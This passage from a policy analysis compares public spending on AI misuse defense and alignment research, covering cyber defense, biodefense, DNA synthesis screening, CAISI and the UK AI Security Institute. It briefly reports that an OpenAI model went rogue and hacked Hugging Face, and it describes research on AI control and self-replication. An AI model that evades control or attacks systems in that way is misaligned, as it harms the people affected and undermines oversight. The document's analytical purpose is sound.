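| CISA | $3 billion | Budget before recent proposed cuts | General |
| Pentagon cybersecurity | $7.4 billion | Fiscal 2025 request | General |

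None of these programs has defense against AI-assisted attacks as its only stated purpose, so a strict count of dedicated spending would exclude them all. A broader count that included just 1 percent of the Pentagon's cybersecurity budget request as misuse defense would add $74 million, five times the challenge's average annual prize money.

### The proposed cut to CISA

The president's plans for CISA are some evidence against the view that the US government favors misuse defense. The fiscal 2027 request would cut the agency's budget by about $707 million, according to Government Executive's *Cuts hit CISA, NIST and IRS in Trump’s FY27 budget* (2026). The cut is nearly a quarter of the agency's $3 billion budget and about 48 times what the AI Cyber Challenge paid in prizes in an average year.

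Congress may well reject the proposed cut. A year earlier, the White House sought to cut roughly $490 million, and resistance in Congress brought the proposals down to between $130 million and $300 million.

Some of the proposed $707 million cut to CISA would fall on work unrelated to AI misuse or hacking. The White House accuses the agency of putting censorship ahead of protecting critical systems, and wants to end its misinformation programs. But those programs seem far too small to explain the cut. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, replied that as of 2023 the agency was spending $2 million on countering information operations, which is less than 0.3 percent of the cut. The request would also end state and local cybersecurity support that the White House considers duplicative, and close the offices that deal with outside partners.

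Other parts of the request include both increases and cuts. The Treasury's office for terrorism and financial intelligence would get another $15.2 million for cyber capabilities, sanctions and work against illicit finance. In the Army's budget, the science and technology lines with "cyber" in their titles fall from $72.4 million in 2026 to $33.7 million in the Department of War's 2027 request, while a separate line for cyberspace forces rises from $5.6 million to $22.9 million. Some of the Army's drop may come from work moving to lines with other names. The Pentagon's total research request rises from $210.4 billion to $343.7 billion, so the Army reductions are not part of a general cut to defense research.

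The CISA cut's effect on the ratio depends on the counting rule. If only dedicated spending counts, the cut has no effect. If 1 percent of CISA's budget counts as misuse defense, the cut reduces misuse-defense spending by about $7 million. At 10 percent, the reduction is about $71 million, more than twice the prize fund of the AI Cyber Challenge. The government could therefore increase its dedicated spending on AI misuse defense while its total spending on defenses that work against AI-assisted attacks fell.

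The cut could also reduce what the government gets from the challenge. The finalists agreed to release their systems as open-source software, so a rural hospital or a small water utility can get them for free. But such organizations often lack the staff and time to improve their defenses, as Sabin points out, and somebody still has to install a free tool and check its patches. The government reaches the local authorities and companies that run much of this infrastructure mainly through the CISA offices that the White House wants to close.

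## Biodefense budgets and DNA synthesis screening

The budget of CISA, the civilian cyber defense agency, is about 200 times the AI Cyber Challenge's average annual prize money. Biodefense programs differ in size even more. The president's fiscal 2027 request includes $3,337 million for the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), the part of the US health department that prepares for epidemics, attacks and disasters. House appropriators would let NIST spend up to $6 million on standards for DNA synthesis screening, which checks orders for custom genetic material, and the customers placing them, for signs of danger. ASPR's request is more than 550 times that amount, but the screening money is much easier to connect to AI misuse.

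### What ASPR's budget pays for

Most of ASPR's money goes to medical countermeasures, which are the drugs, vaccines, tests and equipment that doctors would need after an attack or during an epidemic. One ASPR office, the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), pays companies to take promising products through the late stages of development. Project BioShield then typically buys the first supplies, and the Strategic National Stockpile stores supplies and replaces them when they expire. The table groups the budget lines in ASPR's *Justification of Estimates for Appropriations Committee*, which explains its budget request to Congress.

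| ASPR budget, $ millions | 2026 (enacted) | 2027 (request) |
|---|---|---|
| Developing and buying countermeasures | 2,102.3 | 1,687.4 |
| Strategic National Stockpile | 938.2 | 938.2 |
| "Pandemic Preparedness and Biodefense" | 2.4 | 327.0 |
| Hospital readiness and disaster response | 390.2 | 94.7 |
| Staff and central costs | 259.0 | 289.8 |
| Preparedness and Response Innovation | 4.0 | 0 |
| Total given by ASPR | 3,692.6 | 3,337.1 |

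The first row combines BARDA's research, BioShield's purchases and a program on pandemic flu. With the stockpile, it makes up 79 percent of the 2027 request. (The 2026 lines add up to $3.5 million more than ASPR's own total for that year.)

Even these core programs go beyond biology, covering 17 threats identified by the Department of Homeland Security, including chemical weapons and radiation. BioShield's plans for 2027 include treatments for nerve agents, burns and radiation injuries as well as for smallpox and Ebola.

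The "Pandemic Preparedness and Biodefense" line grew from $2.4 million to $327 million. The money is mainly for a reserve of active pharmaceutical ingredients, the substances that make medicines work, because the United States depends on foreign suppliers for most of its generic drugs. The reserve could be as useful in a trade dispute as in a pandemic. This line is the easiest to misread, since someone searching the budget for "biodefense" could mistake its growth for a surge in protection against biological attack.

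ASPR's total falls by $355.5 million, but without the new reserve it would fall by $680 million, or 18 percent. Money for developing and buying countermeasures drops by a fifth. Hospital readiness and disaster response lose three-quarters of their funding, mostly because the White House wants to end the $240 million Hospital Preparedness Program.

Congress may well reject these cuts. For fiscal 2026, the White House requested $2,826 million for ASPR and proposed ending the hospital program. Congress kept the program and gave the agency $3,693 million, 31 percent more than the request.

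ASPR's *FY 2027 President’s Budget Request*, a summary on the agency's website, shows a $61.8 million cut to the stockpile, while the justification shows no change. The figures differ because the proposed budget moves most of the agency's salaries into a central line, and only the justification adjusts the 2026 figures to match. For the same reason, the summary shows a $395.6 million cut to BARDA, when the comparable figure is $289.9 million.

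In fiscal 2025 the stockpile's inventory was worth $11.9 billion, about 12 times what Congress provided for the stockpile that year. The inventory was bought over many years, so comparing it with a single year of alignment grants would be misleading. Closing three warehouses freed almost $38 million in fiscal 2025, over six times what NIST might get for DNA synthesis screening.

### How much biodefense spending to credit to AI

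ASPR's budget is general spending, and its budget justification presents AI as a tool for tasks such as finding drugs against chemical and viral threats. None of the money counts as AI misuse defense under the purpose test, but some does under the harm test.

The government's budget plan for medical countermeasures gives some idea of how large that share could be. ASPR's *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026) covers fiscal 2025 through 2029 and includes spending by ASPR, the National Institutes of Health, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and the Food and Drug Administration. It estimates the total need at $66.9 billion. About 65 percent of that, roughly $43 billion, is for emerging infectious diseases or for products that work against many threats at once. Pandemic flu is the largest single item, followed by drugs for infections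 that resist existing treatments, and governments would need to prepare for both even without AI.

Much less of the plan's money is for particular agents that attackers might use. The plan includes $2.95 billion for Ebola and related viruses, $2.26 billion for smallpox, $1.40 billion for anthrax and $357 million for botulinum toxin, together about a tenth of the total. Ebola is on the list partly because it also causes natural outbreaks.

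The 65 percent is arguably the part most relevant to AI. An anthrax vaccine helps only against anthrax, while a vaccine technology that can switch quickly to a new target would help against novel pathogens, which are one of the main things people fear from AI design tools. But the same technology would be just as valuable in the next natural pandemic, so its relevance to AI doesn't determine what fraction of its cost to count.

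A more defensible approach is to count only the extra money a government spends because of AI. House appropriators have asked for an assessment that could help identify this money. According to *Biotech in the FY27 Appropriations Process*, a tracker from the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, the House report on the health bill directs ASPR to assess whether stockpile levels adequately account for synthetic biology and "AI-enabled biological threats". The tracker lists no sum for this work. If ASPR then bought an additional $50 million of antiviral drugs because of its findings, that $50 million could reasonably count as AI misuse defense, but the rest of the stockpile's budget could not.

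The plan's $66.9 billion is also an estimate of need, which is a weaker guide to actual spending than a budget request. The agencies estimated their needs for 2027 onward without considering competing priorities. Congress provided $6.7 billion for this work in fiscal 2025. If funding stayed at the level the president proposed for 2026, the agencies would get about half of what they say they need over the five years.

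The gap between need and request is especially large at BARDA. The plan puts the office's 2027 need at $13.7 billion, which appears to include BioShield and pandemic flu. The president requested about $1.8 billion for the same activities, including an estimated $106 million for salaries. Using the plan's figure instead of the request would make this part of biodefense look nearly eight times as large.

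Counting 1 percent of ASPR's 2027 request as AI misuse defense would add $33 million, more than five times the most NIST might spend on screening. It therefore makes sense to report ASPR's budget separately.

The United Kingdom's 2023 Biological Security Strategy covers natural outbreaks and laboratory accidents as well as deliberate attacks, so its funding should also be counted as general spending.

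### How DNA synthesis screening works

An AI model can suggest a dangerous genetic sequence, but someone still has to make the physical DNA. Laboratories usually order it from specialized companies, though some now make it themselves with a benchtop synthesizer, a machine that assembles DNA from a digital file. Screening is meant to stop dangerous sequences at this stage, whether the design came from an AI model or a scientific paper.

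DNA synthesis screening is much older than today's AI models. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces it to 2002, when scientists chemically synthesized poliovirus and showed that the technology could be misused. By the mid-2000s, private organizations had developed screening software that companies could use voluntarily. Federal guidance later recommended that suppliers check the legitimacy of anyone receiving worrying sequences and keep records of the transfers (ASPR, *synthetic nucleic acid screening*).

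On November 5, 2026, the White House issued a stricter DNA screening policy for federally funded research. The nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes how it will work. When a researcher orders a piece of DNA at least 50 nucleotides (genetic "letters") long, the supplier must verify the customer and submit the sequence to a NIST-verified screener. The screener checks for "sequences of concern", stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. Screeners report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, and suppliers report any concerns they cannot resolve.

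Suppliers must keep their records for at least eight years. A benchtop synthesizer must block any job that a verified screener has not authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use. NIST will write the standards, maintain the list of sequences and run mock attacks to test whether screeners and suppliers catch dangerous orders. According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, the health department will coordinate with the Department of Agriculture to publish a list of approved suppliers.

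The table shows who will do this work and where the cost is likely to appear.

| Task | Who does it | Where the cost appears |
|---|---|---|
| Checking sequences | Suppliers and screeners | Company accounts, and possibly DNA prices |
| Verifying customers and keeping records | Suppliers | Company accounts, and possibly DNA prices |
| Making sure that researchers buy from approved suppliers | Universities and other grant recipients | Staff time, some of it paid for by research grants |
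| Writing standards and testing screeners | NIST | NIST's budget |
| Listing approved suppliers | Health department | The department's general budget |
| Investigating reports | FBI and other authorities | Their general budgets |

Only NIST's work is likely to have a separately identifiable public budget figure. An FBI agent who spends a week on a suspicious DNA order is also doing misuse defense, but the cost of that week is included in the FBI's general budget.

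The system has weaknesses that affect what the money buys. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) summarizes coverage in the journal *Science*, where several biosecurity experts described them. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology warned that an attacker could order many short pieces from different suppliers and join them. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that the policy covers newly made synthesizers but not the many already in use. Researchers can also alter DNA without synthesizing it from scratch.

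The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) reports a NIST warning that AI could design dangerous sequences that current screening tools fail to detect. Spending on catching such sequences would clearly count as dedicated to AI misuse defense, even though screening as a whole serves wider purposes. NTI wants Congress to authorize NIST to test screeners against AI-designed sequences.

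### The public money for screening

The $6 million for NIST comes from the House report on the fiscal 2027 Commerce, Justice and Science bill, which has not become law. NIST would use the money to develop and test technical standards for screening. The amount is less than 0.5 percent of what NIST's main research account received in 2026. NIST could also spend less, because the report provides "up to" $6 million.

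A committee report is not a statute, but agencies usually follow its instructions to stay on good terms with the committees that fund them. NSCEB's tracker overstates the force of report language by describing it as having the weight of law once a bill leaves committee.

A separate bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* (2026), would authorize a similar amount. Its latest House text allows $5 million a year for fiscal 2027 through 2031. NIST would research ways to make screening more accurate and secure, and would bring together companies, universities and nonprofits to agree on good practice. The House sent the bill to the Senate on July 21, 2026, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. If the Senate does not pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

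Even if the bill becomes law, NIST may get no additional money. The $5 million is part of a sum that Congress has already authorized for NIST's laboratories, so the bill mainly reserves part of that authorization for screening. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3029, Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* (2025) estimated that an earlier version would lead to $24 million in spending from 2025 through 2030, but only if Congress appropriated the money.

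The $6 million and the $5 million should not be added together, because the first is a proposed limit on one year's spending and the second is permission to fund much the same work. LegiStorm's *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* (2024) records a version introduced in the previous Congress that would also have authorized $5 million a year. Adding all three sums would wrongly suggest that NIST was receiving $16 million a year.

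The screening money is best classed as shared spending, like the AI Cyber Challenge. Concern about AI is one reason for the White House policy, but screening also guards against people who design sequences without AI. The House bill directs NIST to develop guidance on AI risks in biological engineering, but in a different part of the bill from the $5 million. Counting all the screening money as AI misuse defense would change the total by $6 million at most.

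Timing could be a bigger problem for NIST than how analysts classify the money. The White House policy takes full effect in October 2027, so most of the preparation falls in fiscal 2027. NIST is starting that year on stopgap funding, and the policy makes its duties "subject to the availability of funding". According to 王, Drew Endy of Stanford University told *Science* that NIST has a great deal to do in a short time and may not get the money.

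NSCEB lists another House report that directs the White House budget office to produce a crosscut of federal biotechnology spending, which may eventually give Congress a better count of the wider field. The crosscut would be useful here only if it separated biosecurity from research meant to help the biotechnology industry.

### Protection that companies pay for

Governments can also make others pay for protection. The White House policy will require anyone who receives federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop synthesizers from approved suppliers, and suppliers that want these customers will have to screen their orders. Funding recipients who violate the policy can lose their funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years, according to NTI, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole institution.

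The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. A supplier that serves both federally funded and private customers may decide it is simpler to screen everyone, but one that sells only to private buyers has little reason to bear the cost. This seriously limits the protection the policy can provide, because someone planning an attack is unlikely to be using a federal grant. A future president could also revise the policy.

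Congress is considering bills that would go further. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, introduced by Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar, would cover anyone who sells synthetic DNA or synthesis equipment to people in the United States, regardless of who funds the buyer. The Commerce Department would have a year to write the rules, which would include audits and surprise tests. The bill also calls for a way to detect when a buyer splits a dangerous sequence among several suppliers, the tactic Esvelt described. Violators could face court-ordered penalties of up to $500,000 for individuals and $750,000 for organizations. H.R. 10197 was introduced in the House on August 31 and referred to the Energy and Commerce Committee (PolicySoup, *H.R. 10197 (119th)*).

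NTI wants Congress to combine the two bills and pass them early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. As introduced, the Senate bill does not authorize a specific sum, although it would require the government to write regulations, audit suppliers and give them technical help. It would probably do more to prevent AI misuse than the $5 million House measure, but someone searching for dollar amounts would find only the House measure.

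Some of the companies that would pay for mandatory screening support it. *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) presents an open letter signed by leaders of US companies that make synthetic DNA and by the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI. DNA suppliers may support a mandate partly because of competition. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) notes that some suppliers skip screening to save money, which puts those that screen at a disadvantage. A rule for all suppliers would remove that disadvantage. AI companies also have a practical reason to support screening rules, because the work falls on DNA suppliers and their customers, not on AI developers.

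The cost of screening is harder to establish. The Center for Health Security calls the cost to suppliers "modest", but a comparison of spending needs a dollar figure. Companies are unlikely to record this cost separately, because the same employees may check customers for fraud, export-control and biosecurity risks. The number of orders is also a poor guide, since software can clear most of them quickly while a few ambiguous ones take hours of expert time.

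The Congressional Budget Office might publish an estimate of what screening would cost suppliers. It reports whether bills impose duties on private companies, and it found none in the 2024 screening bill, which only assigned work to NIST. The Cotton-Klobuchar bill would impose such duties, so a cost estimate for it would have to consider what suppliers would pay. The estimate should cover only the additional cost, since many suppliers already screen voluntarily.

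Leaving out suppliers' screening costs can distort the comparison. Suppose suppliers spend $30 million a year on screening and NIST spends $6 million. Public budgets would include only a sixth of the total. If the government did all the screening itself at the same cost, public spending on this part of misuse defense would rise sixfold, to $36 million, without making the public any safer.

The federal government probably ends up paying some of the suppliers' cost. If screening makes synthetic DNA more expensive, researchers will pay the higher price from their grants. Universities will also need staff to make sure laboratories buy from approved suppliers, and Esvelt expects the policy to create a great deal of work for their biosafety officers. Federal grants may cover part of the staff's salaries. None of this would appear in a budget as biosecurity spending.

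The cost can also fall on companies in other countries. The United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand have their own screening initiatives, but Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that US market-access rules could spread screening more widely. A foreign supplier that wanted American customers would have to screen their orders and might find it easier to screen everyone's. People in its home country would then get some protection that their government had not paid for or required.

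Adding private compliance costs to the ratio would also mean counting any alignment research that companies do because of a law. It is simpler to limit the ratio to government spending and list rules such as DNA synthesis screening requirements separately.

Rules can't replace all of the spending, however. Gronvall considers screening necessary but only one measure among many, and wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness. The 2027 budget request would cut funding for both countermeasures and hospital readiness, so government spending on biodefense could fall as DNA screening becomes stricter.

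## Government AI testing institutes, which work on both risks

Biodefense and cyber defense belong on the misuse side of the comparison if they count at all. Government institutes that test AI models are harder to classify because a single test can be relevant to both risks. For example, if a model scores high on a test of breaking into computer networks, criminals could use it for attacks, and it could also do serious damage if people lost control of it.

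The second possibility has already occurred. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that one of its own models had gone rogue and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. At a hearing the next day, Representative Jay Obernolte called the episode a "loss of control". Testing models' hacking ability helps officials prepare for both kinds of attack.

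Some of a testing institute's work addresses neither misuse nor alignment. Checking whether a Chinese model repeats government propaganda, for example, does little to prevent a cyberattack or to make AI systems follow human intentions. Testing institutes therefore count as shared spending, with part of the money excluded from both categories.

### CAISI's competing budget figures

CAISI, the US testing center within NIST, has a small budget with an unusual number of published versions.

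| Amount | What it measures |
|---|---|
| $10 million | Upper limit for CAISI in the 2026 appropriation |
| $11 million | Starting point for CAISI in the 2027 request |
| $15 million | 2026 appropriation plus half of a two-year loan |
| $27 million | CAISI's total in the 2027 request |
| $28 million | The same request, as NIST's slides present it |
| $55 million | Minimum for all of NIST's AI research in 2026 |

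In the same passage of the explanatory statement that accompanied the 2026 appropriation, Congress provided "no less than $55,000,000" for NIST's AI research and measurement science and "up to $10,000,000" for work through CAISI, as quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*. The first sum is a minimum for the whole agency and the second is a maximum for one center, so treating the $55 million as CAISI's budget overstates it by a factor of more than five.

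Much of the remaining money supports NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, which has its own AI program. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and its partners treated the two sums separately in an April letter asking House appropriators for more money. FedScoop reports that CAISI also received $10 million in each of the two previous fiscal years, so inflation has slightly reduced what its appropriation can buy.

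The $15 million figure comes from the Institute for Progress, a think tank that wants Congress to give CAISI more money. It combines $10 million in appropriations with half of a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for upgrading government technology. Only half is included because the loan covers both fiscal 2025 and 2026. This is a reasonable estimate of what CAISI had available in 2026, but it assumes that the center used the loan evenly. If NIST repays the loan out of later appropriations, counting both the loan and those appropriations in full would count some of the money twice. The $10 million figure is better for comparing one year's appropriations.

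The 2027 figures for CAISI also differ. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* adds $16.053 million to an $11 million base, for a total of $27 million. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a set of slides by two NIST officials, gives $28.0 million because it adds the entire $17.0 million increase in NIST's AI funding to CAISI's $11.0 million base. But the House Science Committee explains that $0.947 million of that increase is an adjustment to existing AI funding, which covers more than CAISI. The $27 million total is therefore more reliable.

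The same $0.947 million may also explain why the base is $11 million when Congress provided at most $10 million. Adding it to $10 million gives $10.947 million, which rounds to $11 million. If NIST calculated the base this way, the slides include the adjustment twice.

Under the request, NIST would use $11 million of the increase for rapid testing of AI systems and $5 million for research and published evaluations. In its background paper, the House Science Committee confuses that $11 million, which is new money, with the $11 million base that CAISI would have without an increase.

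NIST's spending can also diverge widely from its appropriations. In fiscal 2025 the agency had $51.0 million for AI and obligated $38.2 million. For 2026 it expected to obligate $70.0 million, $14 million more than Congress provided that year, mostly by using money left over from earlier years. Its AI appropriation grew about 10 percent, while its obligations were expected to grow more than 80 percent. These sums cover all of NIST's AI work, so they don't show when CAISI spent its own money.

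### What the 2027 increase would pay for

NIST's description of the increase emphasizes misuse and does not mention loss of control. The money would support testing and research on commercial AI systems, "including for cybersecurity and chemical/biological-related threats", and analysis of Chinese models and their vulnerabilities. CAISI would also assess the state of AI progress in the United States and abroad.

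But much of the planned work isn't misuse defense either. The $5 million for research and published evaluations is meant to promote AI that "protects free speech and American values". In a March presentation, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for CAISI. Two concern the adoption of American AI at home and abroad, and a third is tracking competition with China. The last two are the secure deployment of American AI and its protection from adversaries. Security work could include both misuse defense and research on keeping AI systems under control, but neither is a separate focus area.

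NIST's hiring plan is not much more specific. Its 34 new positions include two senior cyber offense specialists, whose work would clearly be relevant to attacks. They also include five AI research scientists and five AI evaluations scientists, who could alternate between studying misuse and deceptive models. Counting positions by title would assign only 6 percent of the new staff to misuse, which is almost certainly too low given the threats that NIST names.

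Salaries and benefits account for less than a third of the increase. Most of the rest would go to research contracts, other services, equipment and utilities, and only about $0.8 million to grants and similar payments. With the increase, NIST expects to publish eight testing reports on advanced models in 2027 instead of four, rising to 12 instead of five by 2029. The subjects of those reports would show CAISI's priorities better than its budget request does. If nine of the 12 were about cyberattacks and weapons, for example, it would be reasonable to count most of the testing money as misuse defense.

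Until then, any division of CAISI's budget is a guess. One plausible guess is half for misuse defense, a tenth for alignment research and the rest for neither. That would give misuse defense $5 million and alignment $1 million of the 2026 appropriation. The alignment share is less certain because it depends on how much of CAISI's general testing checks whether models behave as intended. If the alignment share were 30 percent, it would come to $3 million of the same appropriation.

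### What Congress has done with the request

The House and Senate appropriations bills don't settle CAISI's budget for 2027. The House Appropriations Committee's summary, *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill*, lists $1.3 billion for NIST. The Senate Appropriations Committee's summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion. Neither includes an amount for CAISI. The 2026 amount was in the explanatory statement, so the documents that accompany the final 2027 law will probably matter more than NIST's total.

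The House total is higher than the president's request of $854 million, but according to Gates and Szakal's breakdown, the extra money would go to a program that helps small manufacturers and to projects chosen by members of Congress. NIST's laboratory programs, the part of the budget that includes CAISI, would get $725.4 million, which is $3.8 million less than the president requested and $118.5 million less than in 2026. NIST could still give CAISI its full increase under the House bill, but it would have to cut other laboratory work slightly more than the White House proposed.

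The stopgap law also delays CAISI's funding increase. If Congress extends the law until March and then approves all $27 million, the center will have only six months to hire the new staff and sign contracts, so its obligations for 2027 could be well below its appropriation.

Separate bills would give CAISI a firmer legal basis. The main one is the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) (H.R. 9363), which Obernolte sponsors. It would write the center into law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, to evaluate national and economic security risks from AI, according to the House Science Committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation*. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the committee approved the bill on June 25.

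H.R. 9363 would authorize $20 million a year for CAISI, $7 million less than the president requested for 2027. That amount would not be a strict limit on appropriations. Obernolte thinks CAISI needs closer to $100 million. He proposed an amendment to raise the authorization to that level but withdrew it because he thought it was too early to know exactly how much CAISI needs. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported the amendment.

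Two other amendments could matter more for the balance between misuse and alignment. The House Science Committee agreed to add research on explainability and interpretability, and to have CAISI track trends in AI systems that carry out AI research on their own. Both concern whether people can keep control of AI systems. If the bill becomes law with these duties, the share of CAISI's budget that goes to alignment should rise even if the total stays the same.

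Representative Ted Lieu's broader bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026), would authorize $10 million for CAISI in 2027. The bill defines "red teaming", or testing a system by trying to make it fail, to cover both misuse and "unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors", so a red-teaming budget would almost inevitably be shared between the two risks. But the bill would also require CAISI to send Congress an annual summary of its budget and priorities, which could make the spending much easier to classify by risk.

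In February, Todd Young, Maria Cantwell and two other senators introduced a separate Senate bill on AI standards (U.S. Senate (2026)). None of the sums in these bills adds to CAISI's appropriation.

### What a larger CAISI might cost

The Institute for Progress estimated what CAISI would need to carry out the tasks the White House has given it. A "limited" center would cost $26 million a year, close to the president's 2027 request. It could run basic tests for cyberattacks, dangerous weapons and hidden flaws in foreign models, but would have little capacity to work with industry or other governments. An "equipped" center that could carry out all its tasks would cost $84 million. The table shows how the Institute for Progress reached that figure.

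| Part of the $84 million estimate | $ millions |
|---|---|
| Developing tests and standards | 24.6 |
| Monitoring AI progress and running tests | 13.7 |
| Sharing findings and working with industry and other countries | 10.2 |
| Bringing AI expertise into government | 3.5 |
| Leadership, support staff, computing, contracts and overhead | About 32 |

The estimate assumes a salary of $195,200 for every employee, or about $350,000 with benefits and other costs. The Institute for Progress concedes that this is too high for administrative staff and too low for senior researchers. It then adds one support worker for every six to ten technical staff and a 10 percent margin for overhead. Contracts and grants add another 10 percent of the resulting sum, and computing adds 8 percent.

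Under these assumptions, the $84 million total implies a staff of roughly 185 and a little under $6 million for computing. The computing figure could be too low, because testing an AI agent on a long task can take many attempts, and the Institute for Progress itself says that evaluators need to experiment to find a model's highest level of ability. If computing cost three times as much as assumed, the total would rise to about $95 million.

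The model also assumes a salary of $195,200, well above the $143,913 to $169,279 that NIST budgets for its new AI scientists. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress that CAISI struggles to recruit because experts can easily earn more in the private sector. If NIST has to pay more than it planned, the president's requested increase will fund fewer than 34 positions.

Like the multiyear plan for medical countermeasures, the $84 million is an estimate of need, and it comes from an organization campaigning for a larger CAISI. CAISI could grow to several times its present size and still do little alignment research, because most of the extra money would go to other work. Interpretability and control, the research areas closest to alignment, are in the model's smallest category, which also covers recruitment programs and AI hackathons.

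The Institute for Progress also gives a much larger figure of $850 million a year, which is what the United States would spend if its testing center received the same share of total government spending as the UK's. This figure is hard to reproduce from the £66 million a year that the UK institute reports. At $1.30 to the pound, £66 million is about $86 million, so the US government budget would have to be about ten times the UK's to reach $850 million. The US federal budget is closer to four times as large, which would give roughly $350 million. The Institute for Progress may have used a higher figure for the UK institute or a different measure of government spending.

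Even a correct calculation would not show that CAISI needs that much, because the number of important AI models doesn't depend on the size of a government's budget, and testing one costs about the same in Washington as in London. The equipped center's $84 million is a more useful comparison because it is almost exactly what the UK institute receives.

### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reports £66 million in funding per financial year, six to nine times the 2026 resources of its American counterpart, CAISI, depending on whether the American loan is counted. UK AISI doesn't say which year this figure is for. It mentions "long-term resourcing commitments" but gives no amount, so readers can't tell from the £66 million whether the budget is growing.

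The institute also has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing. The UK government bought or is building these computers for many users, so most of their cost is not spending on the institute. But the £66 million doesn't include the full cost of the computing available to its researchers, so comparing its budget alone with CAISI's probably understates the difference in what the two can do.

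UK AISI does not report a budget for each team, but it lists seven examples of its research areas. Two are mainly about misuse: how much AI can help with cyberattacks, and how well safeguards prevent misuse. Three are about loss of control: whether AI systems behave as intended ("alignment"), how people can oversee systems that may be misaligned ("control"), and whether systems could copy themselves or evade attempts to control them ("autonomy"). The other two, on AI's influence over people and on making society more resilient, could address both risks or neither.

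None of CAISI's focus areas is comparable to the three on loss of control. Although the two institutes have similar origins, applying one's split to the other would be a mistake.

The simplest estimate divides the budget equally among the seven areas, or about £9.4 million each. The result depends on how much of the work on loss of control counts as alignment research.

| Work counted as alignment research | Misuse defense | Alignment research | Ratio |
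|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment only | £18.9 million | £9.4 million | 2.0 |
| Alignment and control | £18.9 million | £18.9 million | 1.0 |
| Alignment, control and autonomy | £18.9 million | £28.3 million | 0.7 |

The second row is the most defensible. Control research seeks ways to check and correct what an AI system does, so it fits a definition of alignment research that includes checking whether systems follow human intentions. The autonomy work mostly measures what a system could do if it tried to escape control. That matters for judging the danger, but a model that can copy itself may have no tendency to do so.

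Equal weights are a crude assumption, and the list of areas leaves out some subjects, such as chemical and biological weapons. Adding those weapons as an eighth area of equal size would raise misuse defense to £24.8 million and lower the combined figure for alignment and control to £16.5 million, a ratio of 1.5.

Staff numbers don't help much in dividing the budget. The institute has more than 100 technical staff, or around 14 per area if it spreads them evenly. The budget of £66 million is as much as £660,000 for each of them, far more than a typical researcher's pay, so much of it must go to other things, such as policy staff, computing and grants. An area with few researchers could still be expensive if it needs a lot of computing or funds work at universities.

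The institute says it can provide more than £15 million in grants but does not say over what period. If part of this money goes through the Alignment Project, the fund for outside researchers, adding the fund's awards to the institute's full budget would count that part twice. Subtracting those grants from the £66 million before dividing it would avoid this.

Published research could eventually give a better split between misuse and alignment work than a list of research areas. An analyst could sort a year's papers and test reports by subject, then check the result against staff numbers for each team. Papers alone would make misuse work look smaller than it is, because a government would keep secret any detailed findings about how to make a pathogen or break into a power grid.

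### Institutes in other countries

Canada, the European Union, Japan, South Korea and Singapore also have public bodies that evaluate AI safety, but their spending cannot yet be added to the totals.

| Country or region | Yearly budget | Division between misuse and alignment |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $10 million appropriated for 2026 | Not published |
| United Kingdom | £66 million | Not published; research areas allow a rough estimate |
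| Canada | Missing | Missing |
| European Union | Missing | Missing |
| Japan | Missing | Missing |
| South Korea | Missing | Missing |
| Singapore | Missing | Missing |

A missing figure should not count as zero. Filling the gaps by assuming that each institute resembles the American or British one would be just as risky, since those two differ greatly in size and priorities. The EU AI Office's spending is also hard to classify because the office enforces the EU's AI law. Part of its budget pays for lawyers and officials to supervise companies, which is neither a defense program nor alignment research.

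## Public grants for alignment research

A grant program is usually easier to classify than a testing institute, because the call for proposals describes the work the grants can fund. Working out how much of the money is public is harder, because companies and charities help pay for several of these programs and announcements tend to give only a combined total.

### Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

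NSF ran an early grant program for alignment research with two private partners, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and the foundation Good Ventures. The partners planned to give out $20 million, half in fiscal 2023 and half in 2024, in about nine awards a year, according to the call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023). A "learning-enabled system" is anything with a machine-learning component, from a chatbot to a self-driving car. Smaller projects could get up to $800,000 over up to three years, and larger ones up to $1.5 million over up to four.

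In the first round, NSF announced $10.9 million for 11 projects, leaving about $9.1 million of the planned total for the second. NSF has since archived the call, so the program adds no new money to a current count, although a four-year project from the first round could continue into 2027.

Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million. Good Ventures has supplied most of Open Philanthropy's grant money, so this sum probably covers both private partners. If so, public money made up three-quarters of the program's funding, which would be about $8.2 million of the first round.

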